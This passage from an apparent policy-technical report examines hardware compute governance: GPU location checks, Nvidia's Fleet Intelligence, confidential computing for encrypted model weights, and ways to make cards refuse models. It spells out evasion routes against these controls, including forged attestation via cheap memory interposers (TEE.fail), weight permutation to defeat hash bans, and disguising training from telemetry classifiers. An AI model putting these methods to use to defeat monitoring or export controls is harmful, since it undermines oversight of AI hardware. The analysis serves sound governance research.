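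The method also suits a customer checking a cloud company better than a regulator checking an owner. The map is not secret, and the certificate contains no signature that only the GPU could make, so an owner with full control of the computer could record an approved card's timings and submit them while using a different card. A verifier could make this harder by choosing unpredictable measurements each time, but the owner could record very many of them in advance.

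*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests four probes meant to show how busy a GPU is. The tests used an H100 and a T4, an older data-center card, but no consumer cards. Three of the probes give the GPU a puzzle and time the answer: a search for a rare hash, a long calculation whose steps must run in order, or the multiplication of large matrices. A GPU that is also running a language model takes longer because both jobs compete for the same circuits. On the T4, a model that occupied about 9 GB of memory slowed the hash search more than one that occupied about 2 GB.

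The fourth probe checks whether the GPU's memory is free. The verifier fills 60 GB of the H100's 80 GB with random data. At unpredictable times up to two minutes apart, it sends a nonce and asks for a hash that depends on both the nonce and the stored data. An owner who needs the space for a large model has to move some of the random data to the computer's main memory, and fetching it back through the PCIe slot takes time. In 550 measurements, responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in main memory than when it was on the GPU. The delay was clearly visible when the researchers loaded Qwen2.5-72B, a model too big to fit beside the random data.

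Monfared and colleagues do not report how often the probes would raise a false alarm or miss a violation, and leave the choice of thresholds to future work. The 350-millisecond gap is large enough that errors would probably be rare in the simple case they tested, but an owner trying to deceive the verifier might do better than their test software. The probes also can't distinguish one model from another, or a model from some other heavy job. The memory test would be very intrusive on a gaming card, because reserving the same three-quarters of an RTX 5090's 32 GB would leave 8 GB for games.

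### Location from signal delay

Export controls depend on where a chip is, which none of the 64 measurements shows. A verifier can get a rough answer by timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. In optical fiber, light covers about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways, so

distance ≤ ½ × round-trip time × 200 km per millisecond.

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,000 km from the server that sent the request. It is usually much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and equipment along the way adds delay. Each millisecond the chip spends signing its reply also raises the upper limit by 100 km. When servers in several places measure the delay, each measurement gives a circle around that server, and the chip must be where the circles overlap.

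Alpay and Alpay's results show that locating a GPU precisely depends heavily on having a server nearby. In one run, the tightest circle had a radius of 3,168 km, and the test accepted Reykjavik as well as the true location, Sofia. For the B200, they used 169 devices from RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of measurement probes. The closest probe got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which put the GPU within 79 km. Together, the probes placed it within 44 km of its claimed data center and ruled out all 11 false locations. They had to discard one probe that reported an impossibly fast reply because its registered location was wrong, so a verifier needs accurate locations for its probes as well as probes it can trust.

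An owner can delay a reply but can't make it arrive sooner than physics allows, so a fast reply is good evidence that the chip is near the server, while a slow one is little evidence of where the chip is. To show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, a verifier needs the chip to reply quickly to a server well inside an allowed one. Home internet connections add several milliseconds of delay, so this method would be less precise for gaming cards than for data center chips.

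The owner could also put a computer near the server to answer on behalf of a chip somewhere else. Attestation helps detect this if the reply needs a fresh signature from the chip's private key, because the nearby computer has to forward the nonce to the real chip and wait, and the delay reveals the distance. This works only as long as the key stays in the chip. Alpay and Alpay propose their timing map as a substitute for the key, but the nearby computer could have a copy of the map.

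### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Some of Nvidia's customers already use software of this kind. Nvidia (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, which became generally available in May, as a monitoring service for data-center GPUs. The customer installs an open-source program, the agent, on each server. The agent sends data on temperature, power use, errors and configuration to Nvidia's cloud, where the customer can see the whole fleet on one dashboard. The agent also collects attestation evidence, which Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service compares with the reference values to confirm that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is intact. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the service supports Hopper GPUs but attests only Blackwell and its successor, Vera Rubin.

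The location check seems to combine attestation with measurements of network delay. In TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*, an Nvidia official said the feature would use the GPUs' confidential-computing functions and estimate location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) also describes combining server data with network delay. Nvidia has not said exactly how it will verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid, and has not published how accurate its estimates are.

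Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service. Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to join. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia made it compulsory for neoclouds (newer companies that specialize in renting out AI hardware) outside the United States. They will have to give location information for US government audits. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance* reports that the service already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia plans physical inspections at customers' sites but has not disclosed any penalties for companies that refuse.

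The inspections are necessary because attestation works only if the owner lets the card report. Fleet Intelligence can't disable a GPU, as Jacobs points out, and a GPU keeps working after its owner removes the agent. If a GPU stops reporting, Nvidia can't tell from that alone whether the owner has smuggled it abroad, sold it or unplugged it, but it knows who the customer is and can send an inspector. If someone bought a GeForce card from a shop and never sent a report, nobody would notice that the report was missing.

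## Enclaves and encrypted model weights

In controlled deployment, a developer releases a model only in encrypted form and withholds the key until the hardware has shown that it will keep the weights hidden. This requires an enclave that covers both the computer's CPU and its GPU. Nvidia designed the GPU part, called GPU confidential computing, for customers who want to hide data from a cloud company. On a home computer, it would instead hide the developer's weights from the card's owner.

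### From the developer to the GPU

The weights start as an encrypted file, which the developer can publish anywhere. The card's owner starts a confidential virtual machine from a disk image that the developer has approved. The processor creates a new key for this virtual machine and uses it to encrypt whatever the virtual machine writes to main memory, so the owner and the ordinary operating system see only encrypted data. The computer does not yet hold a readable copy of the weights.

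Nvidia's driver, running inside the virtual machine, then opens a session with the GPU's control processor, the GSP. The two agree on a shared secret and derive other keys from it. Gu and colleagues counted 44 keys on an H100: six for the GSP, six for the security processor SEC2, and 32 for the copy engines, the circuits that move data in and out of the GPU. The GPU also blocks most of the rest of the computer's normal access to it. The researchers read all 16 MB of the H100's control-register space from outside the virtual machine. In confidential mode, 99.78% of the reads returned zero, but 1,042 locations still returned values, and Nvidia has not published a list of what they do.

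Next, the processor and the GPU attest. A program in the virtual machine generates a key pair, and the processor includes a hash of the public key *P* in its signed report:

*report* = Sign(*processor's attestation key*, H(*measurements* ‖ H(*P*) ‖ *n*)),

where the measurements identify the software in the virtual machine and *n* is the developer's nonce. The developer's key server checks this report and the GPU's. Intel's attestation service can check both in one workflow. If they pass, the server encrypts the model's key with *P* and sends it. The owner can intercept this message but can't open it, because the matching private key never leaves the virtual machine. The server must insist on the approved measurements. If it accepted any genuine virtual machine, the owner could start one containing a program that saved the weights to an ordinary disk.

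The virtual machine can now decrypt the weights inside the processor chip, while the copy in main memory stays encrypted. The GPU can't read the virtual machine's private memory, so the driver encrypts the weights again with a session key and puts them in a staging buffer, an area of main memory that both can access. A copy engine fetches this ciphertext over the PCIe link, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into a protected region of the GPU's memory. The counter used for encryption changes with every transfer, so the GPU rejects an old message if the owner resends it.

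On an H100, the weights stay as plaintext in a protected region of GPU memory while the model is loaded. A firewall stops the rest of the computer from reading this region. Once a computing circuit has accessed the region, the GPU blocks that circuit from using any memory outside it, so a program can't simply copy the weights out. A copy engine encrypts the model's answers and sends them to the virtual machine. When the session ends, a reset deletes the session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before the rest of the computer can read it.

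### The processor that home computers lack

NVIDIA's confidential mode needs an enclave on the main processor. The driver holds the session keys and handles the weights before they reach the GPU, and on an ordinary PC the owner can read the driver's memory. NVIDIA therefore requires a processor that supports confidential virtual machines through Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP, even for the RTX PRO 6000.

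Intel and AMD offer these technologies on their server processors, Xeon and EPYC. To use them, a home computer would need changes beyond the processor. *TEE.fail* notes that Intel requires at least eight memory modules for TDX, while most home motherboards have two or four slots.

Many home computers once had an Intel enclave, called SGX, which protected individual programs. Intel has discontinued the consumer version, partly for performance reasons, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026). That version could encrypt only 512 MB of memory, far too little to hold a model of 20 or 30 GB, but it could in principle have decrypted a model piece by piece and passed each piece to the GPU.

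The developer could also leave the processor out by encrypting the model's key so that only a private key inside the GPU could decrypt it. The owner's computer would then carry only ciphertext. But the system would still need to control which programs the GPU runs on the weights, or the owner could submit one that output them. In Nvidia's design, the approved virtual machine controls this. Without it, the card's firmware would have to accept only programs signed by the developer, or inspect each program before running it. Gu and colleagues cite Honeycomb, a research system that inspects GPU programs as they load. No consumer card has anything similar for AI models.

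### Memory inside and outside the package

Data-center accelerators such as the H100 use high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, stacks of memory chips inside the GPU's own package.

GeForce cards instead use separate GDDR memory chips. On an RTX 5090, 512 data lines cross the board, each carrying 28 gigabits a second, for a total of 1,792 GB/s. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers reconstructed neural networks by monitoring memory and PCIe traffic. GDDR would be harder to tap than a server's main memory because it has no removable modules and each line runs several times faster. However, the GPU rereads the same weights for almost every word it generates, so an attacker could record unencrypted weights from a few lines at a time and combine the results.

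The RTX PRO 6000 encrypts this traffic, so the die it shares with the RTX 5090 can work with encrypted GDDR memory. Its release notes don't specify the cipher or whether the card can detect altered data, so it is hard to judge how well the encryption would withstand an attacker who changes memory as well as reading it.

Sources disagree about whether newer data-center GPUs encrypt their memory as well. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) lists HBM encryption as an improvement in Nvidia's B100, and *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also describes the weights as encrypted in GPU memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes HBM on both Hopper and Blackwell as plaintext behind access controls. Yin and Wang agree in *The Serialized Bridge* (2026). They found that a chain of 96,000 matrix multiplications on a B300, another Blackwell accelerator,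 took only 0.1% longer in confidential mode, and concluded that no cipher was slowing the memory. But dedicated circuits can encrypt with almost no delay, so the test isn't decisive. Nvidia's release notes are better evidence for the plaintext account, because they mention memory encryption for the RTX PRO 6000 but not for the B200.

### The cost of encrypting memory

*CloakLM* calls the overhead of encrypting HBM prohibitive. Petrie and Aarne made a rough estimate for flexHEG that suggests a more moderate cost. They assumed AES-256, a standard cipher, which takes about 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which detects altered data, adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. The share of a GPU's arithmetic capacity that encryption would need is then

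*share* = *memory bandwidth* × 75 / *operations per second*.

An H100 moves about 3,000 GB/s to and from its memory and can do 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple 8-bit operations a second. Encrypting all its memory traffic would take 2.25 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, or about 11% of that capacity.

For a card with 1,792 GB/s of bandwidth, the same calculation gives

1,792 × 10⁹ × 75 ≈ 1.34 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

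This is a little under 7% of the H100's capacity. The RTX 5090, a gaming card, has a lower peak rate of about 0.84 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so encryption would take about 16% of it.

These percentages are a better guide to energy and chip area than to lost speed. Nearly all of the 8-bit capacity comes from circuits that can only multiply matrices, and AES consists of other operations. If the GPU's general-purpose cores did the encryption in software, the slowdown would be much greater than 16%.

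Dedicated circuits would do the work more efficiently, because they contain only what the cipher needs. Petrie and Aarne point out that solid-state drives and network cards already encrypt data as it passes through. The fastest network cards handle 800 gigabits (100 GB) a second, so a GPU with 1,792 GB/s of memory bandwidth would need the equivalent of about 18 of them. With a suitable cipher mode, the circuits can also do most of the calculation before the data arrives, so the cipher adds almost no delay.

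Measurements on the RTX PRO 6000 provide a check on these figures. Yin and Wang found that confidential mode slowed one text-generation workload by about 10% on that GPU and slowed the same software by about 26% on the B300. They traced most of the slowdown to traffic between the GPU and the processor, so memory encryption probably slows the RTX PRO 6000 by well under 10%.

### Slowdowns on Blackwell

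That traffic is the main cost of confidential computing on Blackwell GPUs. The arithmetic runs at practically full speed, but everything entering or leaving the GPU has to go through encryption and the staging buffer. Yin and Wang measured a drop from 55 to 11 GB/s for ordinary transfers to a B300. Sending a command also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid found that each one cost 15.7 microseconds on a B200 instead of 3.45, so that

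*extra time per step* ≈ *number of commands* × 12 microseconds,

where a step produces one new piece of text for each user. In one test with a 9-billion-parameter model, the software sent about 185 commands per step. The formula predicts 2.2 milliseconds of extra time, and the researchers measured 2.28, on a step that normally took 4.51.

| Workload | GPU | Effect of confidential mode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
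| Multiplying large matrices | B300 | 0.2% slower | Yin and Wang |
| Answering requests at a fixed, low rate | B300 | 1.1% slower | Yin and Wang |
| Generating text with an ordinary (dense) model | B300 | 13–14% slower | Yin and Wang |
| Generating text with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses part of its weights at a time | B300 | 25–28% slower | Yin and Wang |
| Reloading a saved conversation from main memory | B300 | 131% longer wait for the first word | Yin and Wang |
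| 8-billion-parameter model, standard software | B200 | 34–39% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| 72-billion-parameter model, adapted software | B200 | Typically about 1% slower, 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Mixture-of-experts model on four or eight GPUs, adapted software | B200 | 1.5% or about 3% slower | Asad and Grunseid |
| Training on eight GPUs | B200 | 10–13% slower | Asad and Grunseid |

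Much of the range comes from software. Programs that serve language models normally copy one result back to the CPU while the GPU works on the next. In confidential mode, the copy blocks the program and leaves the GPU idle. Yin and Wang recovered 57% of the lost speed in one test by turning this overlap off. They also cut the time to load a 120-billion-parameter model from 287 seconds to 8.4 by sending its weights through several protected channels at once. Most of their figures come from single runs, so small differences are unreliable. Both teams work for companies with an interest in confidential computing, but they published large slowdowns, which makes it less likely that they chose only favorable results.

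A home user usually sends one request at a time, and the slowdown in that case varies widely. Asad and Grunseid found no measurable slowdown for a single request with adapted software. Yin and Wang found a slowdown of 2.42 times for a single request, their worst result for one smaller model. That setup used speculative decoding, which guesses several words ahead and then checks them, and this seems to require many more exchanges with the processor.

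Confidential mode doesn't work with the usual graphics interfaces, so an owner would have to turn it off to play games. According to Gu and colleagues, a change of mode takes effect only when the GPU resets. A home card could therefore in principle switch between protected AI work and games, but not do both at once.

### TEE.fail

The biggest weakness of this arrangement is that the processor's enclave must withstand someone with physical access to the computer. In October 2025, Chuang and colleagues from Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company showed that current server enclaves don't. They used an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets other equipment record the traffic. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and simple soldering irons.

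Intel and AMD encrypt the recorded traffic deterministically, so the same data at the same address produces the same ciphertext until the key changes. Someone who can't decrypt the traffic can still tell when a value repeats. The repeats recorded while an Intel processor signed a single attestation report revealed enough about the calculation for the researchers to recover a private key. That key certifies the keys the processor uses to sign its reports, so the researchers could forge a report for any software. The machine they attacked had Intel's best security status, UpToDate.

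Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attack also requires control of the operating system, but the owner of a computer already has that. It gives the attack time as three minutes, while *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer of enclave-based blockchain systems, puts it at about 15. Either way, an owner could carry out the attack in an evening once somebody has worked out the method.

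The researchers undermined Nvidia's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU. They took a genuine GPU report from another computer and presented it with a forged processor report. Two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, then accepted the machine as confidential, although it was running their workloads without an enclave. A developer's key server that relied on the same checks would have sent the decryption key to the attacker.

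Linking the two reports, so that a GPU's report was valid only with the processor it was attached to, would stop attackers from using a report from a GPU in another machine. But an attacker who could still forge the processor's report could plug in a genuine GPU, run the driver in ordinary memory and read the weights before they reached the card.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on older DDR4 memory. WireTap, by researchers from the same two universities, extracted an SGX attestation key with an interposer that also cost under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. The second attack, Battering RAM, altered memory traffic as well as recording it. Its interposer made two memory addresses lead to the same physical location, which Intel acknowledges let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University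 of Birmingham developed the device, which KU Leuven said cost less than 50 euros and also worked against AMD's SEV.

Intel and AMD both replied to TEE.fail that their products' security guarantees don't cover physical attacks of this kind. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists the fourth and fifth generations of Xeon Scalable processors and Xeon 6 as the platforms involved. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Excluding physical attacks is defensible for a cloud company with guards and locked server rooms, but an enclave protecting a model on a home computer has to keep out the person with physical access to the machine.

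### Fixes and newer attacks

Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update. New hardware could fix the problem by encrypting data differently each time the processor writes it. The discontinued consumer version of SGX did this, which *TEE Anchor* says made it resistant to this type of attack. But the processor must then track how it encrypted each block, which takes memory and time. Intel gave up that protection on its servers when it raised the limit on encrypted memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

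Memory encryption may be easier to secure for model weights than for a whole virtual machine. Weights don't change after loading, so a GPU that chose a new memory key at each load would never encrypt two versions of the same block under one key. Working data, which does change, would still need better protection, as would the processor's attestation key.

Most fixes under way instead concern where the machine is. Some blockchain networks that used enclaves on strangers' computers now check that a processor is in a known cloud data center, or accept only listed processors. Intel has published a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a machine's operator signs a statement that it controls the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* calls this the most important near-term development but notes that its tools have not shipped. *TEE Anchor* also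 relies on an organization to vouch for its machines. All these schemes again depend on trusting the operator and the building. A developer who adopted one would have to exclude home computers.

Some newer attacks don't need an interposer. In May 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The researchers first ran their own code on the chip's security processor, then used a flaw in the access controls on its fuses to read the secret seed behind its attestation key. AMD derives a separate key from this seed for each firmware version, so someone with the seed can sign reports for that chip that list any version, including one that fixes the flaw. Installing the fix therefore doesn't make the chip's reports trustworthy again.

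A key server that accepts several kinds of processor is only as secure as the weakest of them. A developer could limit the damage by dropping a processor model after someone breaks it, but that would also cut off every honest customer who owns one.

### Loading other weights

Even an unbroken enclave protects only what its user chooses to put in it. It would keep a developer's encrypted model from the card's owner, but the owner could turn confidential mode off, reset the GPU and load any model whose weights are public. Petrie and Aarne similarly point out that enclaves for AI developers make it harder to falsify a record of what ran, but don't prevent anyone from using different software without the checks.

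The owner could also run a forbidden model inside the enclave. A confidential virtual machine accepts whatever disk image its user supplies, and the processor provides an accurate report of the contents to anyone the user allows to request one. If nobody requests a report, the encryption hides the model as well as it would hide a developer's secret weights. A government that wanted to stop cards from running certain public models would find monitoring harder, because software outside the virtual machine could not see which model was in memory.

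To restrict models that anyone can download, the card itself would have to examine every workload, with confidential mode on or off, and decide whether to run it.

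## Making a card refuse a model

A card has to recognize a model before it can refuse to run it. A designer could give the card a list of banned models, let it run only models that an authority has signed, train a classifier to infer the workload from its behavior, or accept work only through approved software. Signed firmware would stop the owner from deleting any of these checks. How well the checks worked would depend on what the card could detect about the work it receives.

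### What reaches the chip

A GPU does not receive a model as a labeled object. The driver sends it blocks of numbers and a stream of small programs, called kernels, that multiply, add or rearrange them. Most of the work in a language model consists of steps like

*Y* = *X* × *W*,

where *X* is the text in numerical form and *W* holds the weights of one layer. A physics simulation can use the same multiplication with different numbers. Petrie and Aarne note that each accelerator in a large cluster may appear, on its own, to be doing standard matrix multiplication. A home card usually holds a whole model, so it has all the pieces, but nothing in the arithmetic indicates which model they belong to. Even a rule against all AI would be hard to apply, because many games use Nvidia's DLSS, a neural network that sharpens the picture.

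### Banning models by hash

To enforce a ban list, the card would hash the weights as they arrived and compare the hash with a signed list. In practice, the card would block the wrong file only if the list contained a wrong entry.

The ban would miss any altered copy, because changing one weight changes the hash. A model with 7 billion weights has 7 billion possible altered copies that differ from the original only in the last bit of a single weight.

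People also alter models for ordinary reasons. Home users often run quantized versions, which store each weight in fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller card, and each version has its own hash. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face had more than two million public models by 2025, and that users were increasingly fine-tuning their own versions. A list of hashes would be out of date within hours, and an offline card would not receive updates.

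The card could instead look for weights that are close to those of a banned model. This would catch a flipped bit and probably many quantized copies. But an owner can rearrange a model without changing what it does. For two successive layers,

*W*₂ *f*(*W*₁*x*) = (*W*₂*P*ᵀ) *f*(*PW*₁*x*),

where *f* acts on each number separately and *P* reorders the numbers between the layers. Both sides give the same output for every input, but the weights are in different places, so a position-by-position comparison finds no match. The card could sort the weights into a standard order first, and the owner could look for some other rearrangement. Looser matching would also block more permitted models, such as a safer version that somebody had fine-tuned from the banned one.

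### Approving models, and everything else

With an approved list, the card runs a model only if the authority has signed its hash. Altering a weight no longer helps the owner, because the altered copy has no valid signature.

To refuse unapproved models, the card would have to check every other program it runs as well. Otherwise an owner could disguise an unapproved model as a game, and the chip would do the same multiplications. The authority would have to approve games, simulations and video editors too, along with every update to them. Games are especially difficult because the driver compiles many of their GPU programs on the player's computer, for that particular card. The authority could sign the version that the game's developer ships, but then the card would have to trust a compiler that the owner controls.

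Console makers already approve every game, and their customers accept it. But PC owners expect to run whatever they like, including programs they wrote themselves. An approved list would block each program until somebody reviewed it.

It would also let some forbidden models run. Numerical software multiplies whatever matrices its user supplies, and those could be the weights of an unapproved model. The authority would have to either reject such software, which scientists and engineers need, or approve it and accept that it could run forbidden models.

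### flexHEG's checking processor

The flexHEG design is meant to give the card more context. Petrie and Aarne propose a small checking computer, the guarantee processor, that could monitor the accelerator's memory, kernels, network traffic, performance counters and power use. For stronger guarantees they propose an "interlock", which puts this processor on the only path by which data and instructions enter the accelerator. In a data center they would build it into the network controller. A gaming card has no cluster network, so the interlock would have to go on the PCIe link, which at least carries much less data than the memory does. They put the link's rate at 128 GB/s on an H100 system.

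Because raw traffic is hard to interpret, the user would also declare a compute graph, a list of every operation with the data it takes in and produces. A static declaration describes the whole job in advance, so it can't cover a mixture-of-experts model, which selects the weights for each word as it runs, or a game, where the work depends on what the player does. Those need a dynamic declaration, in which the software reports each operation as it happens.

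To catch false declarations, the checking processor repeats a random sample of the operations and compares the results. If a fraction *f* of the operations is false and the processor repeats *n* of them, its chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If 1% of the results are false and a random sample of 300 is recomputed, the chance of catching at least one false result is about 95%. Petrie and Aarne suggest using a processor fast enough to double-check the work of one of a Blackwell chip's 192 streaming multiprocessors.

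Their estimate of how fast the log would grow looks too low for language models. They assume 10 kernels a second at 1 KB each, or 10 KB/s. In the test by Asad and Grunseid described earlier, a 9-billion-parameter model needed about 185 commands every 4.5 milliseconds, or about 41,000 a second. At 1 KB each, the log would grow by about 41 MB/s, although it should compress well because nearly the same sequence of commands repeats for every word.

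The compute graph also does little to identify which model is running. It shows the architecture and the amount of arithmetic, but a copy fine-tuned to remove a model's safeguards differs from the original only in its weights. To tell the two apart, the processor would still need a list of hashes or signatures, with all the problems above.

flexHEG is better suited to rules about quantity. Petrie and Aarne's main worked example counts all the operations that contributed to a result, even across many accelerators, and could halt a job at a limit such as 10²⁶. At its peak rate of about 0.84 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, an RTX 5090 would take about 3,800 years to get there. A limit low enough to matter on one card would also stop a great deal of harmless work.

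### Approved software as the only way in

The card could refuse kernels from the owner and accept only calls to an approved framework, a library of ready-made operations. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the framework could leave out operations that forbidden jobs need, or require developers to state facts, such as the number of layers, that the framework could check. The card would then receive named operations and their parameters, which are much easier to interpret than raw kernels.

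This would block any legitimate program that needs an operation the framework lacks. Games would be affected most, because they send the GPU their own general-purpose programs through DirectX or Vulkan, and developers would have to rewrite those programs for something narrower. But most language models need only matrix multiplication and a few simple functions, so a framework that can run any of them can run nearly all of them, including forbidden ones, unless it also checks the weights.

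The framework would have to run where the owner can't change it. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting an existing library such as PyTorch, the open-source software that many AI developers use, but warn that it isn't designed to withstand attack. Nvidia's own restrictions aren't always protected from the owner either. According to *Whack-a-Chip* (2024), the company uses its driver, rather than the hardware, to stop consumer cards from exchanging data directly with each other.

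### Recognizing work by its behavior

A classifier can identify what a card is running from patterns in power draw, memory use, temperature and other side effects, without a list of files or programs. Ansari cites one that recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures when nobody was trying to hide it. In April 2026, Ansari wrote that no one had systematically tested such classifiers against evasion.

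*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) reports a test of this kind. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of Nvidia's built-in measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, including the RTX 5080, the RTX 5090 and a laptop RTX 4050. Their classifier was a random forest, which takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees. It told training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training.

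Over five rounds, they tried to disguise training, then retrained the classifier to catch it. To test it on new tricks, they left each of 20 families of evasion out of its training data in turn. Average accuracy on the unseen families was 95.2%, or 92.2% when the test included attackers who had studied the classifier's internals. Against those attackers alone, the retrained classifier caught 43–87%. One such attack ran a copy of the classifier alongside the training and switched to other work whenever the copy began to detect training.

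Rahman and Tajdari call that final round a disaster scenario, in which a developer has stolen the regulator's classifier. On a consumer card it would be the normal situation, because the attacker would own the hardware that holds the classifier and could try disguises against it for months unnoticed. The lower figures are therefore the relevant ones for a home card.

False alarms matter just as much. The classifier judges 30 seconds at a time, so a two-hour gaming session contains 240 judgments. At a 3.06% false-alarm rate, about seven of them would be wrong. The errors would probably cluster, so that some games never caused trouble and others caused it constantly. The test does not show which games would be affected, because Rahman and Tajdari list only scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining, rendering, video processing and idling as non-AI workloads.

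The classifier also depends on measurements that an owner who controls the driver can forge. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200, a data-center accelerator. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models new to the classifier. The clearest sign of training was a brief dip in power draw when the GPU updates the weights, because it spends that time mostly waiting for memory.

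They tested each of four disguises on a classifier trained on the other three. It caught three of the disguises at least 99% of the time. The hardest to detect was diluted LoRA, which hides short fine-tuning updates among long stretches of inference. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute and changes only a small set of added weights. The classifier caught diluted LoRA 48–88% of the time, and an extra rule that looked for the dip raised this to at least 98%.

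The disguises reduced training speed by 28–69%. Rahman and Tajdari argue that slowdowns of this kind make evasion uneconomic for the largest training runs. The slowdowns would hardly deter someone fine-tuning a small model at home, since a 69% reduction in speed turns a three-hour job into an overnight one.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the method as a kind of approved list, training a detector only on recordings of permitted work so that it flags anything that looks different. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. Running continuously, it caught all 188 training episodes hidden among inference, typically within 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it.

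These results are excellent for a data center that runs a few declared jobs, but the method would work badly on a home computer. When Kimpson left recordings of an idle GPU out of the permitted set, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the GPU was idle. Every new game could also set off the alarm until somebody recorded it. If the owner made the recordings, they could include forbidden work. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 windows that set the alarm threshold made the detector miss one hidden training run completely.

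All three detectors distinguish training from other work, but most rules for home cards would concern which model the owner runs. Rahman and Tajdari cite WAVE, a system that told families of inference workloads apart with 87–93% accuracy. It used a debugging tool that added 1,200–5,300% to the running time, and even with perfect accuracy it would have identified only the family. A model and its fine-tuned copy do the same operations in the same order, so their power draw and memory use should be almost identical.

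With error rates like these, shutting down the whole chip at every alarm would be too drastic. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing AI work by restricting parts of the GPU's memory system. A game that the card wrongly flagged might then still run, though perhaps too slowly to play. In simulations of an A100, another data-center accelerator, making the shared cache respond eight times more slowly cut the speed of generating text by 80% but barely slowed prompt reading. Reducing the cache to an eighth of its size mainly slowed prompt reading instead. The circuits would be small and cheap, but Ma and Forzani leave detection to others and assume that nobody can alter the chip.

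### Nvidia's mining limiter

Nvidia has already sold gaming cards that detected an unwanted workload and slowed it down. In February 2021 it launched the RTX 3060 during a cryptocurrency boom, when miners were buying graphics cards faster than shops could stock them. Miners of Ethereum, the main currency mined on GPUs, earned money by calculating hashes as fast as possible. The RTX 3060's software detected this hashing and cut its speed by nearly half.

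Nvidia was confident that owners could not remove the limit. Liu, in *Nvidia Hacks Its Own GeForce RTX 3060 Anti-Mining Lock*, quotes its claim of a "secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS". In March, Nvidia itself released a test driver, version 470.05, that lifted the limit. Some users reported also needing modified firmware, but Liu did not need it. With the same settings, Liu's card went from about 28 million hashes a second to 48 million. It drew about 118 watts at both rates, so a monitor that measured only average power would not have detected the change.

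Nvidia then put limiters on other RTX 30 cards, which it sold as "Lite Hash Rate" models. Miners first found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released software that recovered all of it. HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* describes two weaknesses of such limiters: miners could disguise their programs to fool the detector, and the protection against modified drivers would last only until someone found a flaw that allowed altered firmware to load.

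The handshake may have been sound, but nobody had to break it in March 2021 because Nvidia had released an official driver without the restriction. If a card accepts every official driver, its owner can avoid a restriction by installing any version that lacks it. Nvidia could remove the driver from its website, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it. Rollback protection could have blocked that driver, but only on cards whose owners had installed a newer version.

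The limiter partly worked. Miners took about a year to get full speed from the later cards. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, four months after NiceHash's release, so the cards were less attractive to miners for most of the time they could have mined Ethereum. Nvidia was also protecting its supply of cards for gamers, not public safety, so it had less reason to invest in strong security than a manufacturer under a legal duty would.

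In other respects a model-level restriction would be harder to enforce than Nvidia's limit on Ethereum mining. Every miner had to do the same calculation or the network would reject the result, so Nvidia had only one calculation to detect, whereas people who run models can change them freely. Halving a card's speed also halved a miner's income, but a forbidden model running at half speed would still give the same answers, only later.

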